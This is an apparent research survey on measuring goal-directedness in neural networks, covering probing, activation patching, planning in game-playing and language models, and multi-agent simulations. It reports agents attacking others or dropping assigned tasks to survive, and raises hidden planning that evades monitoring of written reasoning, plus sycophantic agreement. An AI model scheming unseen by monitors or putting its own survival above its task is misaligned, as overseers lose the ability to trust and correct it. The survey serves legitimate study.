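Suppose a scan of the habitual mouse's brain clearly shows where the smell of cheese is coming from, but the mouse turns right anyway. The scan is accurate, but anyone who took it as evidence of the mouse's goal would be misled. A probe has the same weakness, because it can show that a network contains information but not that the information affects what the network does.

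A probe may find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. The network may have produced it as a by-product of another computation, or a flexible probe may have computed the answer from other information in the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

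The usual remedy is *activation patching*. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Arghal and colleagues did this with pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They patched three layers, one at a time, and the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers together changed the move, but only when they patched the tokens that spell out the grid or the token just before the answer.

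We can't learn much from the successful patches, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer. Neither patch involves the tokens before the reasoning, where the maps were clearest. The model may never need a map there, because it can attend to the grid's text whenever it chooses a move. The researchers suggest instead that the information is spread over many layers, so changing one is not enough. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and they describe the causal link as an open challenge.

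Rhyming couplets show more cleanly that a model can hold information without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a couplet and had them write the second. At the line break, a probe could predict the word that would end the second line, and did so better in larger models. This held for the biggest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at the best layer made the second line end in the other rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same patch had almost no effect, although the probes had worked there too. Those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line, and patching the activations at that word did change the rhyme.

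Probing alone would have suggested that all three models choose their rhyme at the line break, which would have been wrong for two of them. Ma and Rui traced Gemma's behaviour to five components that copy information from the rhyming word to the line break. Patching only these five along that path reproduced about 90% of the effect. The main patching result used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is uncertain (interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast between the models is large.

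### Plans that move boxes

The best causal evidence of planning comes from a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. Yet it plays better when given extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests that it does something like planning.

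Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square on the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the network's activations at that square. Probes given the board instead did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for the predictions. The predictions, drawn as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. These routes change as the network computes, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one.

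To test whether these routes guide the player, the researchers changed them. A linear probe has a direction $w_k$ in activation space for each answer $k$, such as "the player will step here from the left" or "the player will never step here". They added that direction to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then changed one layer of the network to mark squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the way to go. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases. The corresponding figures for pushing a box the long way were 56.2% to 80.6%. Random directions of similar size worked in about 30% of cases for the player's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.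 The results for random directions varied widely between sets, so the box result at the first layer is the least secure.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design without using probes. They found that individual channels of its memory hold the plan directly. A channel is a grid of activations laid over the board, and a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

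They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. Observing the network's behaviour would not have suggested this change. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

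So the network has internal states that represent future moves, build up towards an outcome and control what the player does. Anyone who thinks that a goal is a cause inside the agent should find this evidence persuasive. But it depends on knowing the outcome in advance. The researchers knew to look for routes to the targets because Sokoban rewards nothing else. A test for unknown goals would have to work on a network whose aim is in doubt.

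### A network that sometimes ignores the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that controls a mouse in a maze with cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right region of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

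They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the walking distance, so cheese that is near but hard to reach still attracts the mouse. They conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings influence which one it pursues.

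About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels have high activations where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. If the cheese lay in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese lay in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value also often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

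This is close to what supporters of mechanistic tests hope for, because the researchers found a state that represents the cheese, changed it and redirected the mouse. But such a test could also be falsely reassuring. An inspector who found the cheese channels and confirmed that they affect the mouse's moves might conclude that the network pursues cheese, and would be wrong about every maze in which it heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues located machinery for only one of the goals they had seen in the behaviour, and only part of that machinery, since moving the real cheese still steered the mouse better than any of their edits. The edits also worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, as one would expect if the network were still pursuing the corner.

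The researchers learned how the first goal worked by studying the network's internals, but it was the network's behaviour that revealed the second goal. A representation can also cause actions without determining which goal the network pursues. To work that out, a researcher would need to know how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, and the three distances are only a rough guide to this.

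### Planned words in language models

A plan is harder to recognise in a language model, which has no grid laid out in its activations. Much of the causal evidence concerns single words. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Researchers examined the model's *features*, which are patterns of activation that each stand for one concept, and found that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When they changed these features, both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it changed.

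Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a definition with two requirements. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that a representation of a future word influence the words before it. Backward planning looks like acting for the sake of an end, because the model chooses its current words to suit a word it will produce later.

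A simple case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and features representing "accountant" were active before it chose the article. When the researchers switched off such features, the models got "an" wrong more often. When a model had chosen "a" by mistake, multiplying the features by five often corrected it, while multiplying random features did not. These interventions had little effect when the right answer was "a", which is more common and which a model can get right without planning ahead.

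The Qwen models showed less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line gave the second line the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, so these features cause the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* found across many models that steering could change a rhyme or the answer to a question. But in the Qwen models, the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. These models mostly write the line, detect near the end that a rhyme is due, and only then retrieve the rhyme from the first line. Only a few features, for short phrases such as "in the night", seemed to influence the words leading up to the rhyme, and they did so more often in larger models.

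Hanna and Ameisen are interested in this because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme, meaning work towards a secret goal, without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. They found little sign of complex planning in models of this size, though the ability grows with scale. Their method works for rhymes because a planned word eventually appears in the text, so a researcher can start from that word and trace its causes backwards. The method is harder to apply to a hidden goal, which might influence many words without producing any that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from broader actions instead, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. The researcher would first have to find a direction in the activations that represents the action, and few people have tried this.

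## The argument that every test only measures the fit of a model

All the tests depend on researchers' decisions. To find the direction in a model's activations that represents refusing a request, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a refusal. Researchers also decided that the mouse has two moves, that getting the cheese is worth +1, and which labels a probe could give to the squares of a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that because of such decisions, no test measures goal-directedness objectively.

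They don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. To test a system for goal-directedness, a researcher needs a formal model of the agent, its possible goals and its environment.
2. She chooses that model. She doesn't discover it by examining the system.
3. The score tells her how well the chosen model fits the system.
4. So the score is not an objective property of the system.

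The first two premises apply to both kinds of test. In a behavioural test the model is explicit, because someone has to label the decisions and utilities before computing a score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a mechanistic test doesn't need an exact definition of a goal. The researcher collects examples of systems that pursue a goal and systems that don't, trains a probe to tell them apart, and hopes it generalises. But she still has to label the examples, which assumes she can list the possible goals and distinguish between them. Without an exact definition, she will also struggle to check whether the probe has generalised correctly.

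The argument for the second premise relies largely on puzzles. Does a mouse want cheese if it wants cheese with olives but never cheese alone, or if it wants the cheese only tomorrow? People who agree on what "cheese" and "intention" mean could still answer differently, and each answer leads to a different model.

The third premise fits some tests better than others. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is by definition a measure of how well a model predicts. The premise can be stretched to cover capability-conditioned goal-directedness, which compares an agent's real performance with that of a simulated agent using the same abilities in full. It is less suited to experiments that alter a network. Researchers chose the labels for their edit to the box-pushing network, but they then observed the edit's effect when the player took the longer route. Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes that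 read internal states, not to experiments that change them.

### Whether looking inside removes the choice

If the mouse's brain contained its goal in a readable form, a researcher could look there to find out which model was right, instead of having to choose one. Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to mechanistic tests are meant to rule out this possibility.

One objection is that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings, which philosophers call multiple realisability, so a probe that works on one system may fail on another. Another objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might look for cheese while representing only "something yellow", and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus even if she doesn't know it.

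They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier that had to identify which task each network had been trained on. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the second classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

More recent evidence from a language model counts against that conclusion. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current token, whose combined output encodes the next step. They took this output from three tokens before the code for a step began and inserted it into a separate run that had no other information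 about the task. The model then described the coming step correctly more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model carried out the same step in that language up to 96% of the time. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged these matches and gave credit for partial ones, so the figures may be too high.

Both results can be right. Rajcic and Søgaard looked for one encoding shared by many networks, while Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a single network. If every network encodes its goals in its own way, a classifier trained across networks will fail even though each encoding is readable. The classifier's failure is therefore decent evidence for multiple realisability but poor evidence that goals are not encoded at all.

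The language model also gives some support to the idea that goals lie partly outside the agent. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works on what remains, rather than carrying its goal along from token to token. They too had to choose a definition of a goal, and they followed the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, counting a state as a goal if it forms before the action, allows different means and lasts while the action is under way.

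### The claim about Bayesian networks

Rajcic and Søgaard write that both kinds of test start by treating the agent as a node in a Bayesian network. This is true of the causal models that MacDermott and colleagues use, but not of Rajcic and Søgaard's main example of a mechanistic test, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. In that paper, Xu and Rivera start from a Markov decision process without rewards, and their use of Bayes' rule doesn't require a network. Orseau and colleagues don't start from a network either when they compare agents with devices.

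One could defend the claim by translation. Once an MDP has a policy $\pi$ and a fixed number of steps $T$, the probability of a whole run is

$$P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and anyone can draw this as a Bayesian network with a node for each state and action. But the drawing would play no part in Xu and Rivera's definition or in their classifier. For their experiment on Llama-2-7B they dropped the strict MDP structure as well, and relied on an analogy between sparse rewards and sparse training.

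The mistake barely affects the main argument, because the first premise requires only some formal model. Xu and Rivera did choose one, including a discount factor of 0.9 in their small MDPs, which makes a reward count for 10% less with each step of delay. But some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are specific to causal graphs, such as the complaint that two mice watching each other create a loop in the graph. Extending those objections to every test would require a separate argument.

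### Several good interpretations and one score

Rajcic and Søgaard see a deeper conflict between the philosophy behind behavioural tests and the idea of measuring anything. They take Dennett's view to mean that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid, as long as each predicts well in its own context. But measuring something suggests that a single quantity existed in the system beforehand. They conclude that researchers who use Dennett to justify a test give up the possibility of objective measurement. If these researchers then treat the score as a property of the system, they bring back the inner essence that Dennett's approach was meant to avoid.

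Competing interpretations are a particular problem with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer has a good idea of what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. The observer can therefore work out what a dog believes from what it does near unattended food. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. If the model agrees with a user's mistake, this could mean that it wants to be accurate and believes the user is right, or that it wants to please the user and believes the user is wrong.

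Xu and Rivera base their definition of goal-directedness on the intentional stance, which they summarise as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Yet they also report that their classifiers "properly measure a consistent property that is goal-directedness". Everitt and colleagues likewise suggested that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, because the ranking of models was similar across four tasks.

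The conflict is much milder for MEG, which is always relative to a stated goal or set of possible goals. If a mouse always finds cheese at the source of the smell, it can score highly both for wanting cheese and for following the smell. The two scores don't contradict each other, because neither is meant to measure the mouse's goal-directedness in general.

Rajcic and Søgaard go too far when they add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will of course find it. The mouse that moves at random scores 0 on MEG, and Orseau and colleagues' method classified the circling triangle as a device. The researcher chooses the model, but the system's behaviour can still count against the hypothesis that it has a goal.

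### A thermostat in different reference frames

A similar argument comes from reinforcement learning. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of these four conditions requires a commitment that the system itself does not settle, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. Their main example is a thermostat.

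The first commitment is where to draw the agent's boundary. It could contain only the temperature switch, or also the heater, or the people who designed them both. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang on learning algorithms that run on a neural network, where the agent might be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy can depend on which of these counts as the agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that moving the boundary just picks out a different system, and they say their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

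Next, an observer has to decide whether the thermostat is the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues draw on the causal definition of an agent here, and quote Kenton and colleagues that discovering an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model".

Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model leaves out the variable an agent really cares about, their algorithm gives the utility label to that variable's direct causes. Suppose a modeller represents a thermostat together with its designers, who want the people in the room to be comfortable. If the model includes comfort, comfort is the utility and the room's temperature is only a means to it. If the model omits comfort, temperature becomes the utility. Similarly, if the modeller omits the switch, the heater may get the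 decision label.

Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one reasonable choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The relabelling doesn't establish this, because the thermostat and its designers are still an agent in both models. Kenton and colleagues say that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent. The method may also miss a decision if the model includes neither the agent's utility nor any variable between the decision and that utility, though such a model would hardly be a competing account of the thermostat.

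The third commitment concerns goals. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and point out that an observer could say that doing so is its goal. An observer could also say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or to convince everyone that it is a rock. As with the circling mouse, the observer needs some further principle to exclude goals like these.

Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. If any change in output counts, the thermostat adapts every time it switches. But the observer can also describe it as following one fixed rule, "on below 20°", and so never adapting. The same ambiguity arose with the coding agent that stops using a command after reading that the command now deletes files.

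Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof, although they draw on proved results for some of the steps. A proof would have to close the gap between their main claim, which covers any measurement of any system's agency, and the supporting claims, which are about "nearly all" agents, "many" systems or the existence of at least one case. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but mention the option of picking the one that predicts or explains best. This would turn Dennett's stance into a rule for selecting frames, and the commitments would then be less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues make them sound.

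### What each side allows

Abel and colleagues agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a verdict depends on choices made by the observer, but the two groups draw different conclusions. Abel and colleagues consider a measurement of agency incomplete until someone states the frame, and their next step is to define frames precisely and compare principles for choosing them. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure, and want researchers to observe how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations. The two groups also address slightly different properties. Abel and colleagues treat agency as a yes-or-no property, and having a goal is only one of their conditions for it, while Rajcic and Søgaard discuss scores for how strongly a system pursues a goal.

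In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests, because Rajcic and Søgaard do not think the existing measures are fundamentally misguided. They are open to the view that a score is one useful tool among others. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings. They say that some of their technical objections, such as those about goals that an agent cannot reach, would be easy to deal with. They also accept that measuring an agent's abilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory help with these cases.

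A score that met their request would take longer to report. For the mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten, the score would be 0.19 nats of evidence for the goal of getting cheese over uniform random choice, in a model with two moves and two equally likely places for the cheese. Abel and colleagues would presumably want much the same information, plus a statement of the boundary between the mouse and its surroundings.

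### Testing one choice of model against another

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal to Rajcic and Søgaard's paper since it was posted in August 2025. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites their paper as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, and also probes the agent's activations. But Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes as well. The grid experiments still needed an MDP to define the best moves and a fixed list of labels for the squares, so the first two premises apply to them in full. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* disagrees and proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

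A more substantial response to the problem comes from work on groups of agents, though it was not written as a reply. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) accept that any variable counts as an agent if its utility function may give every outcome the same number. They note that such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy also changes in response to at least one change in the mechanisms around it.

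They then define when a simple model is faithful to a more detailed one. Let $\tau$ translate outcomes of the detailed model into outcomes of the simple one, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. Leaving aside some technicalities, the simple model is faithful if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid do(y)\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid do(\omega(y))\big),$$

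where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. A researcher should get the same answer whether she intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies the result, or simplifies the intervention and makes it in the simple model.

They apply this to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The detailed model has two agents, and neither has the reward as its utility, because the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. The simple model has one agent, which maximises the reward. Kenton and colleagues had drawn both diagrams and called both accurate. The number of agents and their goals depend on the chosen variables, as Abel and colleagues would expect, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that the simple model is faithful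 to the detailed one.

Other simplifications fail. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, their predictions had 88.6% less error when the median vote won, 95.0% less under a more elaborate system called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, and 9.3% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The last result may only mean that the neural network they used for $\omega$ failed to learn a good translation, and they also had to choose a form for the countries' utility functions. Still, the evidence can count for or against a choice of model.

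Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on what such a choice can achieve. If none of the parts that make up a supposed decision ever responds to changes in the mechanisms around it, no faithful simple model can turn them into a non-trivial agent. This holds provided that every possible intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simple model keeps all the different inputs to the decision separate. Under those conditions, nobody can make a rock into an agent by describing it more coarsely. A modeller would have to move the boundary to include something that does respond, such as a plumber who picked the rock to fit the pipe.

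## The case for studying goal-directed behaviour in multi-agent simulations

Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the grid, so that mice A and B are both in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese, see what the other does and choose a direction. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Suppose B sees A walk away from the smell. A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and B can't choose well without knowing which.

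A version with two pieces of cheese makes the dependence easy to calculate. Say the piece on the left is worth 3 and the piece on the right is worth 2, and mice that choose the same piece share it equally. If B goes left with probability $q$, A can expect

$$\text{left: } 3(1-q) + 1.5q = 3 - 1.5q, \qquad \text{right: } 1(1-q) + 2q = 1 + q.$$

Going left is better for A if $q$ is below 0.8, and going right is better if it's above 0.8. The same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. This game has three: A goes left and B right, A goes right and B left, or each goes left with probability 0.8. So knowing that A wants as much cheese as possible isn't enough to predict which way it will go.

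An agent's utility can depend on another agent's decision even when the two cooperate. If mice A and B both benefit whoever finds the cheese, B's success feeds A, so A's utility depends on where B searches, and A should search somewhere else. This contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard, who write that A's utility doesn't depend on B's decision in this case.

### Why the computation grows

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams* in 2003 for problems like this. They are causal influence diagrams in which each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. From one, an analyst can draw a second graph showing which decisions depend on which others. If B's choice of rule depends on A's rule, but A's choice doesn't depend on B's, the analyst can work out A's rule first and then B's. If each depends on the other, as in the game with two pieces of cheese, the analyst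 has to solve for both at once by looking for an equilibrium.

Koller and Milch's method splits a large problem into smaller games and solves them in succession, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work still grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A mouse that can face ten situations, with four moves in each, has $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, about a million. Two mice have about a trillion pairs of policies, and three have about $10^{18}$ combinations. The analyst also has to assume that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and usually that each knows the game's structure and knows that the others know it.

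An *interactive POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) models the situation from one mouse's point of view, which avoids the search for an equilibrium. Its hidden state includes how the other mouse thinks. Mouse A considers several models of B, each of which may contain B's models of A, and so on. With ten candidate models at each level, there are 1,000 chains of belief at three levels and a million at six. Rajcic and Søgaard note that people rarely reason beyond two or three levels, which gives a researcher who studies people some reason to stop there, but for an AI agent she would have to choose the depth herself.

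### Scoring one mouse at a time

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes it computationally intractable to model goal-directedness. This is a fair worry when predicting how both mice will behave from their goals alone. Scoring only A is easier, because the researcher can observe B. Once she holds B's policy fixed, B is part of A's environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. If B reacts to A's earlier moves, the state has to include them, but this is still an ordinary single-agent problem.

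Another objection is that two mice watching each other create a loop in the causal graph. The loop arises because the mice in this example choose simultaneously and yet see each other's choices. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, every arrow points forward in time and there is no loop.

However, a score for A holds only relative to B's policy. Take a mouse A that always goes left, and score it with maximum entropy goal-directedness, in the version that turns negative when a system does worse than random:

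| B's policy | A's expected cheese, going left | A's expected cheese, going right | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3 | 1 | +0.69 |
| Left four times in five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Always left | 1.5 | 2 | −0.69 |

A does the same thing in every row, but it seems to pursue cheese in the first and avoid it in the last. The middle row is the biggest problem for the measure. If A also goes left four times in five, the two mice are in equilibrium, so neither could do better by changing only its own policy. Yet both score 0, because A can expect 1.8 whatever it does when B's policy is fixed, and the same is true for B when A's policy is fixed. The value of the cheese explains why the mice go left four times in five, but the score can't reflect that.

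So goal-directedness can still be measured when there is a second mouse, but the score has limited use. Someone who plans to release an AI agent among unfamiliar agents wants to know how its behaviour will change depending on which agents it encounters, and she can't learn that from one score against one fixed partner. This is a better argument for running agents together than the argument from intractability.

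### The proposal

Rajcic and Søgaard's alternative is "rolling the tape", or letting a system run and watching what it does. They want to do this in realistic simulations, because running a dangerous system in the real world would be irresponsible, just as trainee pilots use simulators before they fly planes. The agents would act on one another and on a shared environment. Researchers would watch for features of goal-directed behaviour, such as persistence, sensitivity to norms and causal intervention, and ask under what conditions they arise. They would not specify a goal in advance or look for one inside the agents.

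Rajcic and Søgaard take part of their inspiration from biology, citing work on mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity that tracked how far an animal had got through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. If so, a search for a representation of cheese might find nothing, even in a mouse that reliably gets the cheese.

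Rajcic and Søgaard ran no simulation of this kind. Their only experiment tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its weights. They also don't say how to measure persistence or sensitivity to norms, and they leave open what observations would guarantee that a system is safe. The case for simulation therefore depends on other people's work, and the example Rajcic and Søgaard cite is a study of agents that share a natural resource.

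### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then fish simultaneously. The simulator then reveals all the catches and the agents discuss them. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A run counts as a survival if the fish last 12 months.

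If there are $h$ tons in the lake and the agents take $x$ tons in total, the stock doesn't shrink as long as $2(h - x) \geq h$, which means $x \leq h/2$. With a full lake, the agents can keep taking 50 tons a month in total, or 10 tons each, indefinitely.

Piatti and colleagues also tested two other stories with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river. They ran each model five times in each story. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the resource survived, for every model that kept a resource going at least once.

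| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The other models, including Llama 3 and the smaller Claude 3 models, never reached the end of the year, and most exhausted the resource in the first month.

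Piatti and colleagues then changed the conditions, most effectively by adding a sentence that told each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would start to shrink. They based it on *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. With Llama-3-70B, the resource had not survived in any run before the change. Afterwards it survived in every run of the fishery and the river, but still in none of the pasture. The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit as a number, so they may have done better because they no longer had to calculate it, rather than because they were thinking morally.

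In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before the experiment added a newcomer instructed to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The overall survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The fishery still survived in every run, but the pasture and the river never did. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it.

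When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking, more of the catches exceeded the sustainable limit. In the fishery, the share of GPT-4o's catches that were over the limit rose from 0.35% to about 32%, though the fish still lasted the year. Across all the scenarios, stopping communication did not reliably change how long the resource lasted.

GovSim has a basic problem as an example of the proposal, because the researchers specified a goal. They wrote in every agent's prompt that each fisherman's goal is to optimise his income in the long run. The results also depend heavily on ability. Some models could calculate the sustainable limit for themselves, which meant forming a belief about what the others would do. These models kept the resource going for longer, and this skill accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time. So a group that empties the lake in a month may be greedy,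 or may not have foreseen that the fish would run out.

Still, the experiment with the newcomer gives some idea of what the proposal could offer. The researchers disturbed a group and observed whether the group kept to its routine and whether the newcomer adopted that routine. They couldn't have observed either in a test of a single agent.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, came closer to the proposal by giving their agents rules but no objective. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

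The agents looked for food and reproduced without instructions to do either. In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%, while GPT-4.1 did neither. Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed a zone the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the zone every time.

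The researchers conclude that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing. The treasure test is the best evidence for this, because agents gave up an assigned goal for one nobody had assigned. But all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials in each condition. The prompts were also less neutral than they sound, because they included a statement that agents could "attack and kill" others for energy, a list of each agent's descendants, and a request for its thoughts and feelings. A model trained on a lot of fiction might treat these as cues for a story about survival.

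In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed even the threat of death. His agents worked alone, so this was not a simulated society, but it is the purest case of agents being given no goal. He told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each of them three times for ten cycles. The agents could store memories and leave notes for their next cycle.

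All the GPT-5 and o3 agents gave themselves projects. One o3 agent began with how ants find food and invented a variant of a search algorithm based on ant trails. It wrote a program to test the variant and spent the last cycle looking for bugs, although it could not run the program. All three Claude Opus 4.1 agents instead wrote philosophy about their own nature. Szeider thinks these habits reflect the models' training rather than real self-awareness.

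The o3 agent stuck to a self-chosen aim for most of its run, which is persistence in the ordinary sense. However, its prompt described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", and it began by setting itself the objective of building up knowledge through continuous exploration. The prompt may therefore have suggested the goal without assigning it. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out more generally that an agent's implementation and system prompt always constrain the goals it sets itself, however vague the prompt is.

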